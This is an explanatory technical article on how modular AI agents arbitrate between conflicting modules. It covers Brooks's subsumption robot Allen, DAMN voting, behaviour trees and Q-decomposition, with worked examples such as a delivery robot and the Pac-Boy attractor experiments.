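# Arbitration between separately optimized modules inside one AI agent

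## What arbitration between modules is

Arbitration is how an AI agent made of several modules settles on a single action. Engineers often design or train the modules for different purposes, such as reaching a destination or avoiding obstacles, so the modules can call for incompatible actions at once. Roboticists have worked on this since the 1980s, often under the name "action selection". The problem also arises in reinforcement learning, flight control, driver assistance and language models.

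A robot that delivers parcels along city pavements might have one module that plans for speed, another that keeps it away from people, and a third that manages the battery. Suppose the robot is late and low on charge when a woman steps out of a doorway just ahead, leaving room to pass. The speed module proposes driving on, the people module proposes stopping, and the battery module proposes turning back to the charging point. The robot can do only one of these, and none of the three modules contains a rule for choosing among them.

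A *module* is a part of an agent that someone designed or trained for its own objective, and that proposes or scores actions. Its *objective* is whatever its builders meant it to achieve. The *arbiter* is the rule or component that determines the agent's action from the modules' proposals; it may be a trained network or a single line of code. A *hidden conflict* is a disagreement between modules that is not visible in the agent's ordinary behaviour or in the records its overseers read. If the robot stops for the woman, a passer-by sees a well-behaved machine, and overseers can't see that two of its three modules favoured something else unless the log keeps their proposals.

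Software engineers call a version of this the feature interaction problem, in which independently developed components combine in ways nobody anticipated. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a drone carrying an organ to a transplant patient. A path planner steers the drone toward the hospital, but a separate safety feature steers it toward the nearest land once the battery falls below 10 percent. When turbulence drains the battery, the safety feature switches on, but the planner has no information about this and keeps issuing commands to fly on.

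### Why builders use separate modules

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, point out that an agent with several needs and one body has to settle conflicts somewhere. Designers who train a single learner to do everything settle them early, by combining every objective into one reward, whereas in a modular agent the arbiter settles them later, when it combines the modules' scores for each action.

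Letting modules learn separately and settling their conflicts later can make learning far easier. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Separation of Concerns in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a robot that collects *n* pieces of fruit on a 10-by-10 grid. A single learner must handle every combination of robot and fruit positions, which comes to 10^(2n+2) situations, or a trillion for five fruits. A module responsible for one fruit needs only the positions of the robot and that fruit, so it handles 10,000 situations. Five such modules handle 50,000 in total, can learn in parallel, and can be reused in other tasks once trained. However, they do not solve for the shortest route round all the fruit, which is a form of the travelling salesman problem. Van Seijen and colleagues aim only for a reasonable route.

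An experiment by Dulberg and colleagues offers some support too. They built a small grid world in which an agent had to keep four internal levels, comparable to hunger and thirst, near a set point of 5. They compared one large network with four smaller ones, one per level, with the same total number of parameters. The modular agent stabilized sooner and needed almost no deliberate random exploration. Halfway through training, the experimenters fixed one level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered. The single network lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady. This is a toy world, but the researchers had tuned the settings shared by both agents to suit the single network.

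A more practical reason to separate modules is that they are easier to test. Orzechowski, Burger and Lauer (2020), in *Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles Using a Hierarchical Behavior-Based Arbitration Scheme*, build a car's decisions from blocks such as lane following, lane changing and emergency stopping. Each block has its own conditions for when it applies, so a team can write and test it without changing the others. For an aircraft to be allowed to fly, its developers must show that safety constraints hold despite any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. This is often infeasible for a large neural network. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, argue for putting safety into a small separate mechanism and verifying that mechanism. Verification then gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex,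 and engineers do not have to repeat it after every update. The paper adds that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

### States, rewards and Q-values

Most of the terms for comparing what modules propose come from reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including where the robot and the woman are and how much charge remains. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. A *reward* is a number the agent receives after a step, and training shifts the policy towards collecting more total reward.

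Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.9, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 one step earlier and 0.81 two steps earlier. An agent is short-sighted when γ is close to 0 and gives distant rewards nearly full weight as γ approaches 1.

The *Q-value* of an action in a given state is the total discounted reward to expect from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards:

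Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, r₁ the reward after the first step, and E an average over whatever chance may bring.

Suppose the delivery robot can go forward, stay or go back, and γ is 0.9. The customer's door is three steps ahead and the charger is six steps behind. The speed module earns 1 when the robot reaches the door. Its Q-value for going forward is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because the robot arrives on the third step. Its Q-value for staying is 0.73, because the robot arrives one step later. The battery module earns 1 when the robot reaches the charger. The people module earns −1 if the robot touches someone, and its estimated chance of contact is 2 percent for going forward, 1 percent for going back and zero for staying. Each module's figures assume that the robot follows that module from the next step on.

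| Module | Forward | Stay | Back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| People | −0.02 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Battery | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Sum | 1.27 | 1.26 | 1.24 |

Each module ranks a different action first.

### Ways to arbitrate

Under *fixed priority*, the designer ranks the modules at design time, and the highest-ranked module with a proposal controls the agent. If the people module ranks highest, the robot stays put. The classic related scheme is subsumption, Rodney Brooks's layered robot design.

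*Adding up values* means that every module scores every action and the agent takes the action with the highest total. In the table, that action is moving forward, past the woman, and its total is the highest by 0.01.

In *learned gating*, a trained component selects or weights modules according to the situation. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (Staples, 2026) tests one such design on a simulated forager. The agent computes a priority for each of four controllers (stabilize, avoid, approach, explore) and converts the priorities into weights that add up to one.

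*Switching to a trusted backup*, known as the Simplex architecture, lets an advanced but unverified controller run the system until a monitor detects that the controller is about to make it unsafe. A simpler, verified controller then takes over.

*Filtering by constraints* leaves the main module's command unchanged unless it would break a stated limit, and then changes it, usually as little as possible. Such a safety filter might slow the delivery robot to a crawl beside the woman without stopping it.

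The narrow win for "forward" depends on the size of the contact penalty, which is set outside the arbiter. If the designers had set that penalty at −10 instead of −1, the total for going forward would fall to 1.09 and the robot would stay. The scale of a module's rewards therefore acts as an implicit priority. Orzechowski and colleagues met a related difficulty in their car, where some arbiters pick the manoeuvre with the lowest expected cost. These arbiters need comparable cost estimates, which can tie together blocks that were meant to be independent. The team advises using such arbiters rarely and with simple costs.

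### Selecting and blending

An arbiter can take one module's action whole or mix several, which may produce an action that no module proposed. If a robot has a bollard in front of it, and one module steers left of it while another steers right, the average of the two commands drives the robot into the bollard. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016), which deals with robots under joint human and automatic control, warns that averaging can turn two safe inputs into a collision, and that it can be very hard to predict when. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that this happens because the set of safe commands may be nonconvex, so the line between two safe commands can pass through unsafe ones.

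Selecting one module avoids this but can make the agent dither. When two modules rank almost equally, a little sensor noise can flip the choice at every step. *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (2026) identifies frequent switching under noisy or missing measurements as a weakness of rule-based arbitration, and replaces the switch with a continuous gate between two fixed controllers. Orzechowski and colleagues keep the switch and add hysteresis, a bias towards the behaviour already running.

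Summing scores is a form of selection, though the chosen action need not be the one that any module scores highest. It also handles the bollard case better than averaging does, provided both modules give "straight ahead" a very low score.

Switching and blending overlap. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) treats switching as a special case of blending in which one side has all the weight. The arbiter that Staples tested uses a blending formula, but its training objective favoured concentrated weights, and by the end of training one controller at a time held nearly all the weight. Over six training runs, the modular agent averaged a return of −2,799, against −3,778 for a single recurrent network, though its returns varied more between runs. This is modest evidence that an arbiter can learn to select decisively. It does not cover the harder case of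 separate objectives, since all four controllers trained together on one reward.

### Coherence and safety

An agent is safe if it stays within stated limits, and coherent if the whole does not defeat its own aims. Hobbs and colleagues define safety strictly, as remaining within constraints for all future time. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is therefore unsafe, even though it has not hit anything yet. But the definition does not require the car to get anywhere. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, show that summed values can leave an agent standing still forever because its modules favour different goals. Such an agent is incoherent but may still stay within its limits. A delivery robot with only the speed module, by contrast, would be coherent but a danger to everyone on the pavement.

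The organ drone shows how the two can trade off against each other. If safe landing always has priority, the drone is protected but the organ may spoil. Chu and colleagues propose relaxing the conflicting requirements just enough that both can be met in a weaker form, for example by lowering the landing threshold from 10 percent to 5, or to 8 percent with slower flight. The mission then still makes sense as a whole, but the battery is more likely to die in the air.

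*Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical work on agents made of parts, describes coherence as subsystems not working at cross purposes. In its example, an agent building a house starts a sub-agent to build the stairs. The sub-agent should pursue stairs only as part of a house, without having to keep track of the whole house-building problem. The work suggests that this may not be very difficult when engineers deliberately design every part. It treats parts that nobody designed as the greater problem. These can arise when a search over many possible programs finds one that is itself optimizing for something. The builders then have no list of modules to rank and may not know that there is anything to arbitrate.

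### Four questions about any arbiter

We can compare arbiters as different as a priority list and a trained gate by asking the same four questions about each. The answers are simple for the organ drone, which ranks safe landing first.

- **Who or what decides when modules disagree?** The operator who wrote the priority list, before take-off and without knowing which flight would test it.
- **What does the design guarantee, and on what assumptions?** It guarantees that the landing command wins once the charge reads below 10 percent. A safe landing also requires that the reading is right and that land is within range. Hobbs and colleagues make the general point that a guarantee derived from a model lapses when the real system departs from the model significantly.
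- **What does the agent do when the arbiter is wrong?** If a faulty sensor reports a low battery, the drone lands with plenty of charge and the patient waits. The planner's commands cannot override the list, however good the case for flying on.
- **What can an overseer see?** A drone that lands. The planner goes on issuing commands to continue to the hospital, the arbiter discards them, and a log that stores only executed commands will contain no trace of the disagreement.

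## Brooks's robot Allen: fixed priority between layers

Allen was a mobile robot that Rodney Brooks's group built at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the mid-1980s. It was the first robot to use subsumption, in which newer layers of control can override older ones. Flynn and Brooks (1987), in *MIT Mobile Robots*, describe its wheeled base, ring of 12 sonar sensors, and cable to a separate computer that ran the control program. Most mobile robots of the time sensed, built a model of the world, planned, and carried out the plan, always in that order. Gat, in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recalls that Brooks's robots were already racing around the laboratory while robots of the older type were still computing.

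### Layers, state machines and wires

Brooks set out the design in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). The design divides control into levels of competence, each an informal description of how the robot should behave in any environment it meets. At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects. At level 1 it also wanders, and at level 2 it also heads for distant places that look reachable. Brooks listed five more levels, from map-making up to reasoning about how objects behave, but had not built them.

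The builders write and debug level 0 first and never alter it afterwards. The next layer can read data from inside level 0 and feed replacement data into it. Level 0 keeps running and receives no information about the interference.

Each layer consists of small finite state machines, which are programs that are always in one of a few named states and change state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. No machine Brooks had written needed more than sixteen states. The machines send messages along one-way "wires" and have no shared memory or central controller. Brooks called the machines modules, but for arbitration each layer is a module, because it is the layers that have separate objectives.

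A higher layer overrides a lower one in two ways, each using an extra wire. *Suppression* replaces a machine's usual input with the message on the wire and blocks the usual input for a set time. When a message on the wire triggers *inhibition*, the machine's output is blocked for a set time and nothing is sent in its place.

In the 1986 version, a single message could hold control for a long period. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes shortening that period to two ticks of the robot's clock, or about 0.08 seconds on most of the group's robots. A higher layer then had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it crashed or stopped sending them, the lower layer regained control almost at once. The time limit does not protect against a higher layer that keeps sending bad commands.

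### One decision, from echo to wheels

Allen's control program treats every sonar echo as a force that pushes the robot away from the detected object and weakens with the square of the distance. A machine called Feelforce adds up these forces. When only level 0 is running, a second machine, Runaway, drives the robot away whenever the total is large enough. In this mode Allen would sit in an open space until somebody came near, and two people could herd it through doors or between rows of disk drives.

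Level 1 adds a machine called Wander, which picks a new heading about every ten seconds, and another called Avoid, which treats that heading as a pull and adds it to the pushes:

direction of travel = pull towards the heading + sum of the pushes, each of strength k/d²

Here *d* is the distance to the object and *k* is a constant. Suppose the pull has a strength of 1, as does the push from an object one metre away. If the chair is two metres away, 45 degrees to the left of the heading, it pushes with a strength of one quarter, and the robot veers about 12 degrees to the right. At one metre the push is four times as strong and the robot veers about 68 degrees. Avoid then sends its command to the wheels, where it suppresses the command from Runaway.

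Level 2, the explore layer, chooses a distant place and sends Avoid a heading toward it, which suppresses the heading from Wander. Avoid still steers Allen away from the chair as before, so Allen does not follow the explore layer's heading exactly. The explore layer therefore has to track the robot's real movement from its wheels and send corrections.

### Which way authority runs

In Allen, the higher layers, which were added later, override the lowest layer, which avoids obstacles. A safety override has the opposite priority. In the organ drone, for example, the emergency landing feature overrides the route planner. Allen's ordering could cause collisions, but the 1986 paper reports none in several hours of running, though it adds that the moving obstacles were deliberately kept slow.

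Allen still avoided obstacles for two reasons. First, the command that replaced Runaway's already accounted for the obstacles, because Avoid had included the same pushes in its sum. Second, level 0 contained a separate reflex that halted the robot when something was directly ahead, and Brooks notes that this reflex kept working unchanged under the higher layers. Both protections came from the way Brooks wired this robot, since the rules of subsumption would also have allowed a higher layer to leave out the pushes and block the halt signal.

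*Mobile Robot Control* (Simpson, Jacobsen and Jadud, 2006) illustrates suppression with an imaginary robot whose purpose is to make the world's largest treacle pudding. Its pudding-seeking module can suppress the module that avoids walls. If the pudding is on the far side of a wall, the wall module sends "stop" and the pudding module sends "go forward", but only the second command reaches the motors. The robot drives into the wall even though its wall module is working correctly.

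Something similar happened in the controller that Simpson and colleagues built. One behaviour stopped the robot if anything came within 20 centimetres of its forward-facing laser, and otherwise sent it forward. They describe this behaviour as a protective reflex that acts whatever else the robot is doing. But another behaviour, which backed the robot away from objects ahead, could suppress it for one second at a time, and the robot reversed into walls. This case differs in that both behaviours belonged to the same level, and the suppressed one could not detect the wall behind the robot. Still, it could only send "stop" or "forward", so the robot would not have reversed if its commands had got through. To fix this, the team added another layer, which used the rear sonars to inhibit the reversing behaviour when there was no room.

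A conflict between two layers could also leave Allen standing still, which an onlooker could easily mistake for idleness. Faulty sonar readings sometimes led the explore layer to choose a goal behind a wall. The robot approached until the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out. Avoid ignored motions too small to matter, so it sent no command and Allen stopped. After a few seconds, another of Allen's machines detected the lack of movement and started a search for a new goal. It could get the robot moving again without identifying the conflict.

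### The trouble with more layers

Allen had only three layers. *Layered Control Architectures in Robots and Vertebrates* (Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney, 1999) reports Brooks's remark that a good scheme of overrides becomes harder to design as layers are added. For each new layer, the designer must decide which wires to tap and for how long, and these choices have to fit with all the earlier taps.

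Gat quotes a more damaging complaint that Hartley made in 1991 after working with subsumption, which is that the design is not modular enough. Upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so engineers cannot design them independently, and a small change at the bottom can require redesigning the whole controller. In Allen, for example, the level 1 sum uses the output of Feelforce, a machine inside level 0. If an engineer rescaled those forces to make level 0 more cautious, the wandering and exploring behaviour would also change.

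Hartley also objected that ranking one behaviour above another can be artificial, and that the low level should sometimes override the high one. Brooks's 1986 paper gives a supporting example of a robot that inspects railway track. Getting off the track matters little until the robot hears a train, and then it matters far more than the inspection. A fixed ranking works here only if the designer has foreseen the train and wired in a condition for it.

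Brooks had already partly answered Hartley's first complaint in 1990, when he described a programming language that groups the state machines into behaviours. No behaviour can access another's internal workings, which limits the damage from changing them. But behaviours can suppress and inhibit one another, so the designer still has to decide which one takes priority. Brooks also proposed that behaviours communicate less by wire and more through their effects on the world. Hartley found this useful in only a few cases, because very similar situations can call for different responses depending on what the robot is doing.

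Gat compares two robots. Herbert, the most ambitious of the subsumption robots, was meant to find soda cans in an office and bring them back, but there is no record of it completing the task without a fault. Tooth, a smaller robot from 1989, collected styrofoam cups and took them to a light beacon, and it ran for many dozens of trials without failing. Tooth also had layers, but its higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of replacing their results. The comparison is at best suggestive, because Gat went on to develop a rival architecture and concedes that Herbert's task, which required finding cans by vision, was much harder. But it fits what happened in Allen, where the explore layer's heading worked like advice because Avoid could adjust it to steer round a chair.

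### A central selector

Prescott and colleagues propose adding to the layers a single selector that receives input from every behaviour. They model it on the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain. On their account, the basal ganglia constantly inhibit the circuits that produce movement. Other brain systems send them bids for control, and the strength of a bid depends on what the animal senses and needs. The basal ganglia then stop inhibiting the movement with the strongest bid and continue to inhibit the others.

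A selector of this kind replaces a fixed ranking with one that depends on the situation. Designers can still favour safety by weighting an escape behaviour heavily enough to win on a weak signal of danger. They can also add hysteresis by letting the current winner keep control at a lower bid than it needed to take over.

Wiring is another argument for a central selector. If each of *n* behaviours can inhibit every other directly, the designer needs n(n − 1) connections. A central selector needs only one connection in and one out for each behaviour, or 2n in total. For ten behaviours, that is 20 connections instead of 90, and an eleventh adds two instead of 20. Subsumption does not require a connection between every pair, so it needs fewer than n(n − 1).

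Some of the biological evidence comes from experiments on rats. When researchers blocked the output of the basal ganglia to a region that controls orienting movements, the rats could still locate and bite an object near their whiskers, but they could not resist turning towards anything that touched those whiskers. When damage left the basal ganglia's inhibition permanently on, the rats at first made no spontaneous movements. Even after they could walk and eat again, they would sometimes enter a corner and stand there, stepping and moving their heads in a fixed pattern. Prescott and colleagues liken this to robots that get stuck in corners, turning alternately left and right. The experiments support the idea that selection is separate from the control of movement, but they are much weaker evidence that a robot would work better with a copy of the mechanism.

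Centralizing the choice is also risky because, as *Cross paradigm analysis of autonomous agent architecture* points out, an architecture that focuses attention centrally may miss dangers. A reflex like Allen's halt signal avoids this problem because it doesn't have to win a competition before it acts.

### Votes between behaviours

In the schemes so far, one behaviour prevails and the others' preferences are ignored. Julio Rosenblatt's Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation (DAMN), which steered Carnegie Mellon University's Navlab vehicles, instead collects every behaviour's preferences as votes. Each behaviour scores every candidate steering command between −1 and +1. The arbiter multiplies each score by that behaviour's weight, adds up the results for each command, and picks the command with the highest total. Rosenblatt (1997), in *DAMN*, stresses that this lets several goals influence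 the choice at once without averaging their commands. It therefore avoids the bollard problem that averaging creates.

Suppose a vehicle's goal is straight ahead and a rock is in the way, slightly to the left. The obstacle behaviour has a weight of 0.75 and the goal behaviour 0.25.

| | Hard left | Soft left | Straight | Soft right | Hard right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
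| Seek goal | −0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Weighted total | 0.00 | −0.60 | −0.20 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

If obstacle avoidance has fixed priority, the vehicle turns hard right and loses time. If goal seeking has fixed priority and its command replaces the other, the vehicle drives straight at the rock. Voting selects soft right, which is not the top-ranked command for either behaviour but is acceptable for both.

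The drawback is that other behaviours can outvote obstacle avoidance. In this example, "straight" wins once the weight on avoidance falls below about 0.22. DAMN vehicles reached their goals and avoided obstacles with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 as well as with 0.9 and 0.1, but both settings heavily favour avoidance. The arbiter also rescales all the weights to add up to one, so each new behaviour reduces the share of the existing ones unless the operator compensates. Adding the votes also assumes that 0.6 from one behaviour means as much as 0.6 from another, the kind of assumption at issue in impossibility results about voting.

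DAMN handles speed differently. Each speed behaviour outputs a maximum speed, and the arbiter chooses the lowest, so any one behaviour can slow the vehicle down regardless of how many others allow a higher speed.

### Fixed priority in current robots

Fixed priority remains common, often in the form of a behaviour tree, a branching diagram of conditions and actions. Behaviour trees began in computer games, and *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) reports that they have become popular in both industrial and research robotics. A signal called a tick runs down from the root at a regular rate, and each part that receives it returns success, failure or "running".

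In a behavior tree, the fallback node sets the priority. *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (2026) explains that this node tries its branches from left to right and succeeds as soon as one of them does. A delivery robot's tree might have "if a person is close, stop" on the left, "if the battery is low, go and charge" in the middle, and "deliver the parcel" on the right. This order of priority is the reverse of Allen's because the designer has put safety first.

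*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a modified behavior tree that keeps a pointer to the next step instead of restarting from the root and rechecking the whole ranking at each tick. Its fallback node tries one thing and runs one sequence if that fails. This suits a task with a natural order, such as opening a door and walking through it. However, a higher branch cannot automatically interrupt, so anything urgent needs another route to the motors.

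Command multiplexers apply priority to the motor commands themselves. A multiplexer might receive speed commands from a joystick and a navigation program, and pass on the joystick's commands whenever it receives any. As in Brooks's later design, the multiplexer can return control to the lower-ranked source if the higher-ranked one sends nothing for a set time.

Arbitration graphs, used in the car of Orzechowski and colleagues, are based partly on subsumption and allow different rules at different levels. In a design from *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (2025), the top arbiter for automated driving uses fixed priority, while the one below it, for urban driving, compares costs.

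In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Spieker, Le Large and Lauer (2024) point out that the safety of a behaviour tree depends heavily on how the designer arranges its parts, a weakness Allen shared. (Spieker is listed as Orzechowski on the earlier car paper.) To address this, they add a verifier to the arbitration graph. The arbiter ranks the behaviours that apply, gets a command from the first and checks it. If the command fails, the arbiter moves on to the next behaviour.

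One demonstration of the idea uses the game Pac-Man. A bug stops the "eat the closest dot" behaviour from producing a valid command. The next behaviour, "move randomly", proposes running into a wall, and the verifier rejects that as well. Pac-Man then stays where it is. This last resort is not checked, so the designers must be right that standing still is safe. The rest of the protection depends on the verifier's assumptions being correct.

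These newer designs also make it harder for an overseer to find out what the lower-ranked behaviours would have done. Allen's layers all ran at once, so an engineer could in principle have recorded the commands that the higher layers suppressed. A priority arbiter of the kind Spieker and colleagues describe stops at the first command that passes, and a fallback node stops at the first branch that succeeds, so the behaviours ranked below it compute no output in that cycle. If the delivery robot stops for a pedestrian, engineers cannot learn from its log what the delivery branch would have done unless they run that branch in the background and record its output.

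## Pac-Boy: adding up what each module wants

Pac-Boy is a simplified version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man. In 2017, researchers at Microsoft Maluuba used it to study an agent with about 40 modules, one for each piece of fruit in a maze and one for each of two ghosts. The arbiter adds up the modules' scores for each move, much as DAMN did with its votes. Each score is a Q-value, which predicts the future reward from a move. That reward depends on who chooses the moves that follow. If the designers build in the wrong assumption about who that is, the agent can stand still forever, even though every module has learned its own task perfectly.

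### Q-decomposition

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) sets out the basic design. The agent's overall reward is the sum of the modules' rewards. Each module learns Q-values for its own reward and reports one for every available action, and the arbiter takes the action with the largest sum. The arbiter learns more from these Q-values than it would from a single recommended action, because it can also see how much the module would lose if it got its second or third choice instead. As with DAMN's votes, adding the values together requires the modules' units to be comparable.

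A module improves its Q-values after every step. It moves its old estimate for the latest action part of the way towards a target, which is the reward it has just received plus γ times the value of the agent's new situation. Two standard learning rules measure that value differently:

Sarsa: rⱼ + γQⱼ(s′, a′)

Q-learning: rⱼ + γ maxₐ Qⱼ(s′, a)

Here rⱼ is module *j*'s reward, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the agent's next action. Sarsa (short for state, action, reward, state, action) uses module *j*'s value for a′, even if that action suits a different module. Q-learning uses the value of module *j*'s highest-valued action. With a single learner, the two usually agree because the learner mostly takes its highest-valued action. In a modular agent, the arbiter may well take an action other than module *j*'s highest-valued one.

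Russell and Zimdars found that the agent as a whole becomes optimal if its modules use Sarsa, but not if they use Q-learning. Laroche and colleagues give a short proof of the first half. Suppose every module sees the full state, and a′ is the action with the highest total in s′. Adding up the modules' Sarsa targets gives

Σⱼ rⱼ + γ Σⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a′) = r + γ maxₐ Σⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a)

where r is the agent's total reward. The right-hand side is the Q-learning target for a single learner that receives all the rewards. The modules, taken together, therefore learn exactly what that single learner would.

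If each module uses Q-learning instead, the last term becomes γ Σⱼ maxₐ Qⱼ(s′, a), which is a sum of maxima instead of the maximum of a sum. This is never smaller, and it is larger whenever no single action is best for every module, so the agent overvalues states where the modules disagree. Russell and Zimdars call this the "illusion of control", according to *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

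The delivery robot's Q-values contain the same error. The total for waiting one step counts a trip to the door, three steps ahead, and a trip to the charger, six steps behind, as if the robot could set out on both at once. Ignoring the people module, if the robot has to go to the door first and then the charger, going forward is worth 1.12 and waiting is worth 1.01. Adding the two modules' values gives 1.29 and 1.26 instead. The error inflates the value of waiting more than that of going forward, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.11 to 0.03.

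### How the agent gets stuck

Laroche and colleagues show that waiting can come out ahead. In their simplest example, an agent can stay put, achieve goal 1 for a reward of r₁, or achieve goal 2 for a reward of r₂. Achieving either goal ends the episode, so the agent can never have both. Each goal has a module that learns by Q-learning. The first module values staying at γr₁, on the assumption that the agent will go for goal 1 at the next step. The second values it at γr₂, on the assumption that the agent will go for goal 2. The totals are:

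- stay: γr₁ + γr₂
- goal 1: r₁
- goal 2: r₂

With both rewards at 1 and γ at 0.9, staying scores 1.8 and moving to either goal scores 1. The agent stays, and because the totals are the same at every step, it keeps staying and never earns a reward.

This resembles Buridan's ass, the hypothetical donkey that dies because it cannot choose between food and water, except that the agent can get stuck even when one goal is better than the other. If r₁ is 3 and r₂ is 1, staying scores 3.6 and the better goal only 3. In general, the agent gets stuck whenever γ is greater than the larger reward divided by the sum of the two. Breaking ties at random would not help, because there is no tie. If the modules instead learned the value of what the arbiter actually does, their values for staying would fall as the agent stayed put and earned no reward, until one of the goals scored higher.

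Laroche and colleagues call such states *attractors*. One of their examples from Pac-Boy places the player next to a wall on the south side, with fruit two steps away to the north, east and west. Moving into the wall leaves the player in place at no cost. With γ at 0.9, the modules report these values:

| Module | North | East | West | South (wall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North fruit | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
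| East fruit | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| West fruit | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Sum | 2.36 | 2.36 | 2.36 | 2.43 |

The wall scores 3γ² and each fruit scores γ + 2γ³, so the wall scores highest for any γ between 0.5 and 1. Every module ranks the wall second. Choosing it only postpones the decision, and the agent chooses it again at every step. In DAMN, by contrast, a second choice could be a useful compromise, such as steering around a rock on the way to the goal.

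An agent can also get stuck moving around without ever eating. In another example, it stands in a block of four open squares surrounded by eight pieces of fruit. If γ is above 0.5, moving to another square in the block scores higher than stepping out to eat, and after the move it faces the same choice again.

### Ruling the traps out

Designers can prevent attractors by making the modules short-sighted enough. To see why, group the modules by favourite action. Let G be the total value that the group with the most at stake expects from its favourite, and let R be the corresponding total for all the other modules. Waiting one step delays everything by one step, so it is worth γ(G + R). Taking the first group's action is worth G to that group. The other modules lose at most two steps, one for the move and one to undo it, so they keep at least γ²R. Acting is therefore at least as good as waiting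 when G is at least γR. With |A| available actions there are at most |A| − 1 other groups, and none has more at stake than the first, so the condition is certain to hold if

γ ≤ 1/(|A| − 1)

The proof assumes that moves are deterministic, that the agent can undo each one, and that no reward is negative. With four moves, γ has to be one third or less. In Pac-Boy the limit rises to one half, because the player stays stuck only where some action, such as walking into a wall, leaves it in place.

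Attractors also cannot arise, for any value of γ, if every action is at least as good for each module as wasting a turn. Scheduling tasks can meet this condition, since work on one job doesn't undo progress on another. Navigation tasks don't, because a step in the wrong direction leaves the agent further from its goal than standing still would.

### Three assumptions about later moves

Instead of shortening the modules' horizon, designers can change what the modules assume about later moves. Laroche and colleagues compare three methods.

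*Egocentric* planning is the Q-learning method, which computes each module's values as if that module will choose every later move. Learning converges reliably, though to the inflated values, as long as each module's observations are enough to predict what it will observe next.

*Agnostic* planning assumes that all later moves are equally likely. Because every module makes this assumption, their values add up correctly and create no attractors. However, the total is the value of moving at random. An agent that picks the best action by this total will do better than a random one, but may still be far from optimal. For example, it would avoid a narrow bridge because an agent taking random steps there would probably fall off.

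*Empathic* planning assumes that the arbiter will choose the later moves, as in the Sarsa proof. It leads to the optimal policy if every module receives the full state, but that removes much of the reason for having separate modules, which were supposed to avoid learning over an enormous number of situations. A module that receives only the player's position can't determine the arbiter's next move, because that move depends on all the remaining fruit and both ghosts. With partial information there is no proof that learning converges, although it always did in the team's experiments.

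### The Pac-Boy experiment

The maze is an 11-by-11 grid with 76 open positions. The player always starts in the same place, and each of the other 75 positions has a 50% chance of holding fruit. Two ghosts move at random. The player gains 1 point for eating a piece of fruit and loses 10 for touching a ghost. The game ends when the fruit runs out or after 300 steps. A single learner would face about 10²⁸ possible states, whereas a fruit module deals with only 76 and a ghost module with 5,776. When the player eats a piece of fruit, its module switches off.

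Training ran for 50 rounds of 20,000 steps, with 80 test games after each round. The highest average score possible is 37.5, and random play scores about −80. One comparison agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard single learner, whose score stopped improving at around 20.

With γ at 0.9, the egocentric agent walked to the centre of the maze and stood there until a ghost approached. It dodged the ghost perfectly but kept ignoring the fruit, and it scored barely better than the weakest comparison agent. With γ at 0.4, the same method was near-optimal and learned fastest. Heading for the nearest fruit is a good plan in this maze, so short-sightedness did it little harm.

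The agnostic agent, with γ at 0.9, rarely ate all the fruit. Its ghost modules' penalties included the chance that the player would blunder into a ghost, so they outweighed the last few pieces of fruit even when the ghosts were far away. One passage of the paper attributes this caution to the empathic method. That must be a slip, because the paper elsewhere reports that the empathic agent was near-optimal, and its first version describes the agnostic agent as especially cautious around ghosts. The empathic agent had some trouble with the last fruit, and it took about 20 more turns to finish than the short-sighted egocentric agent.

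The ranking changed when the researchers added random noise to every module's reward at each step. The empathic agent did better than the short-sighted egocentric one, even when the variance of the empathic agent's noise was 100 times larger. With γ at 0.4, fruit on the tenth step is worth only 0.0003, compared with 0.39 at 0.9, so noise easily obscures it. Lowering γ therefore removes the attractors but makes distant goals very hard for the agent to detect.

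The first version of the paper also mentions a mixed design that combines egocentric ghost modules with empathic fruit modules. It performed very well even with a high γ. Ghosts only repel the player, so their modules never make waiting between two goals attractive. This suggests that designers can choose the egocentric or empathic assumption separately for each module, though the evidence comes from one small game.

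### Why accept the wrong values?

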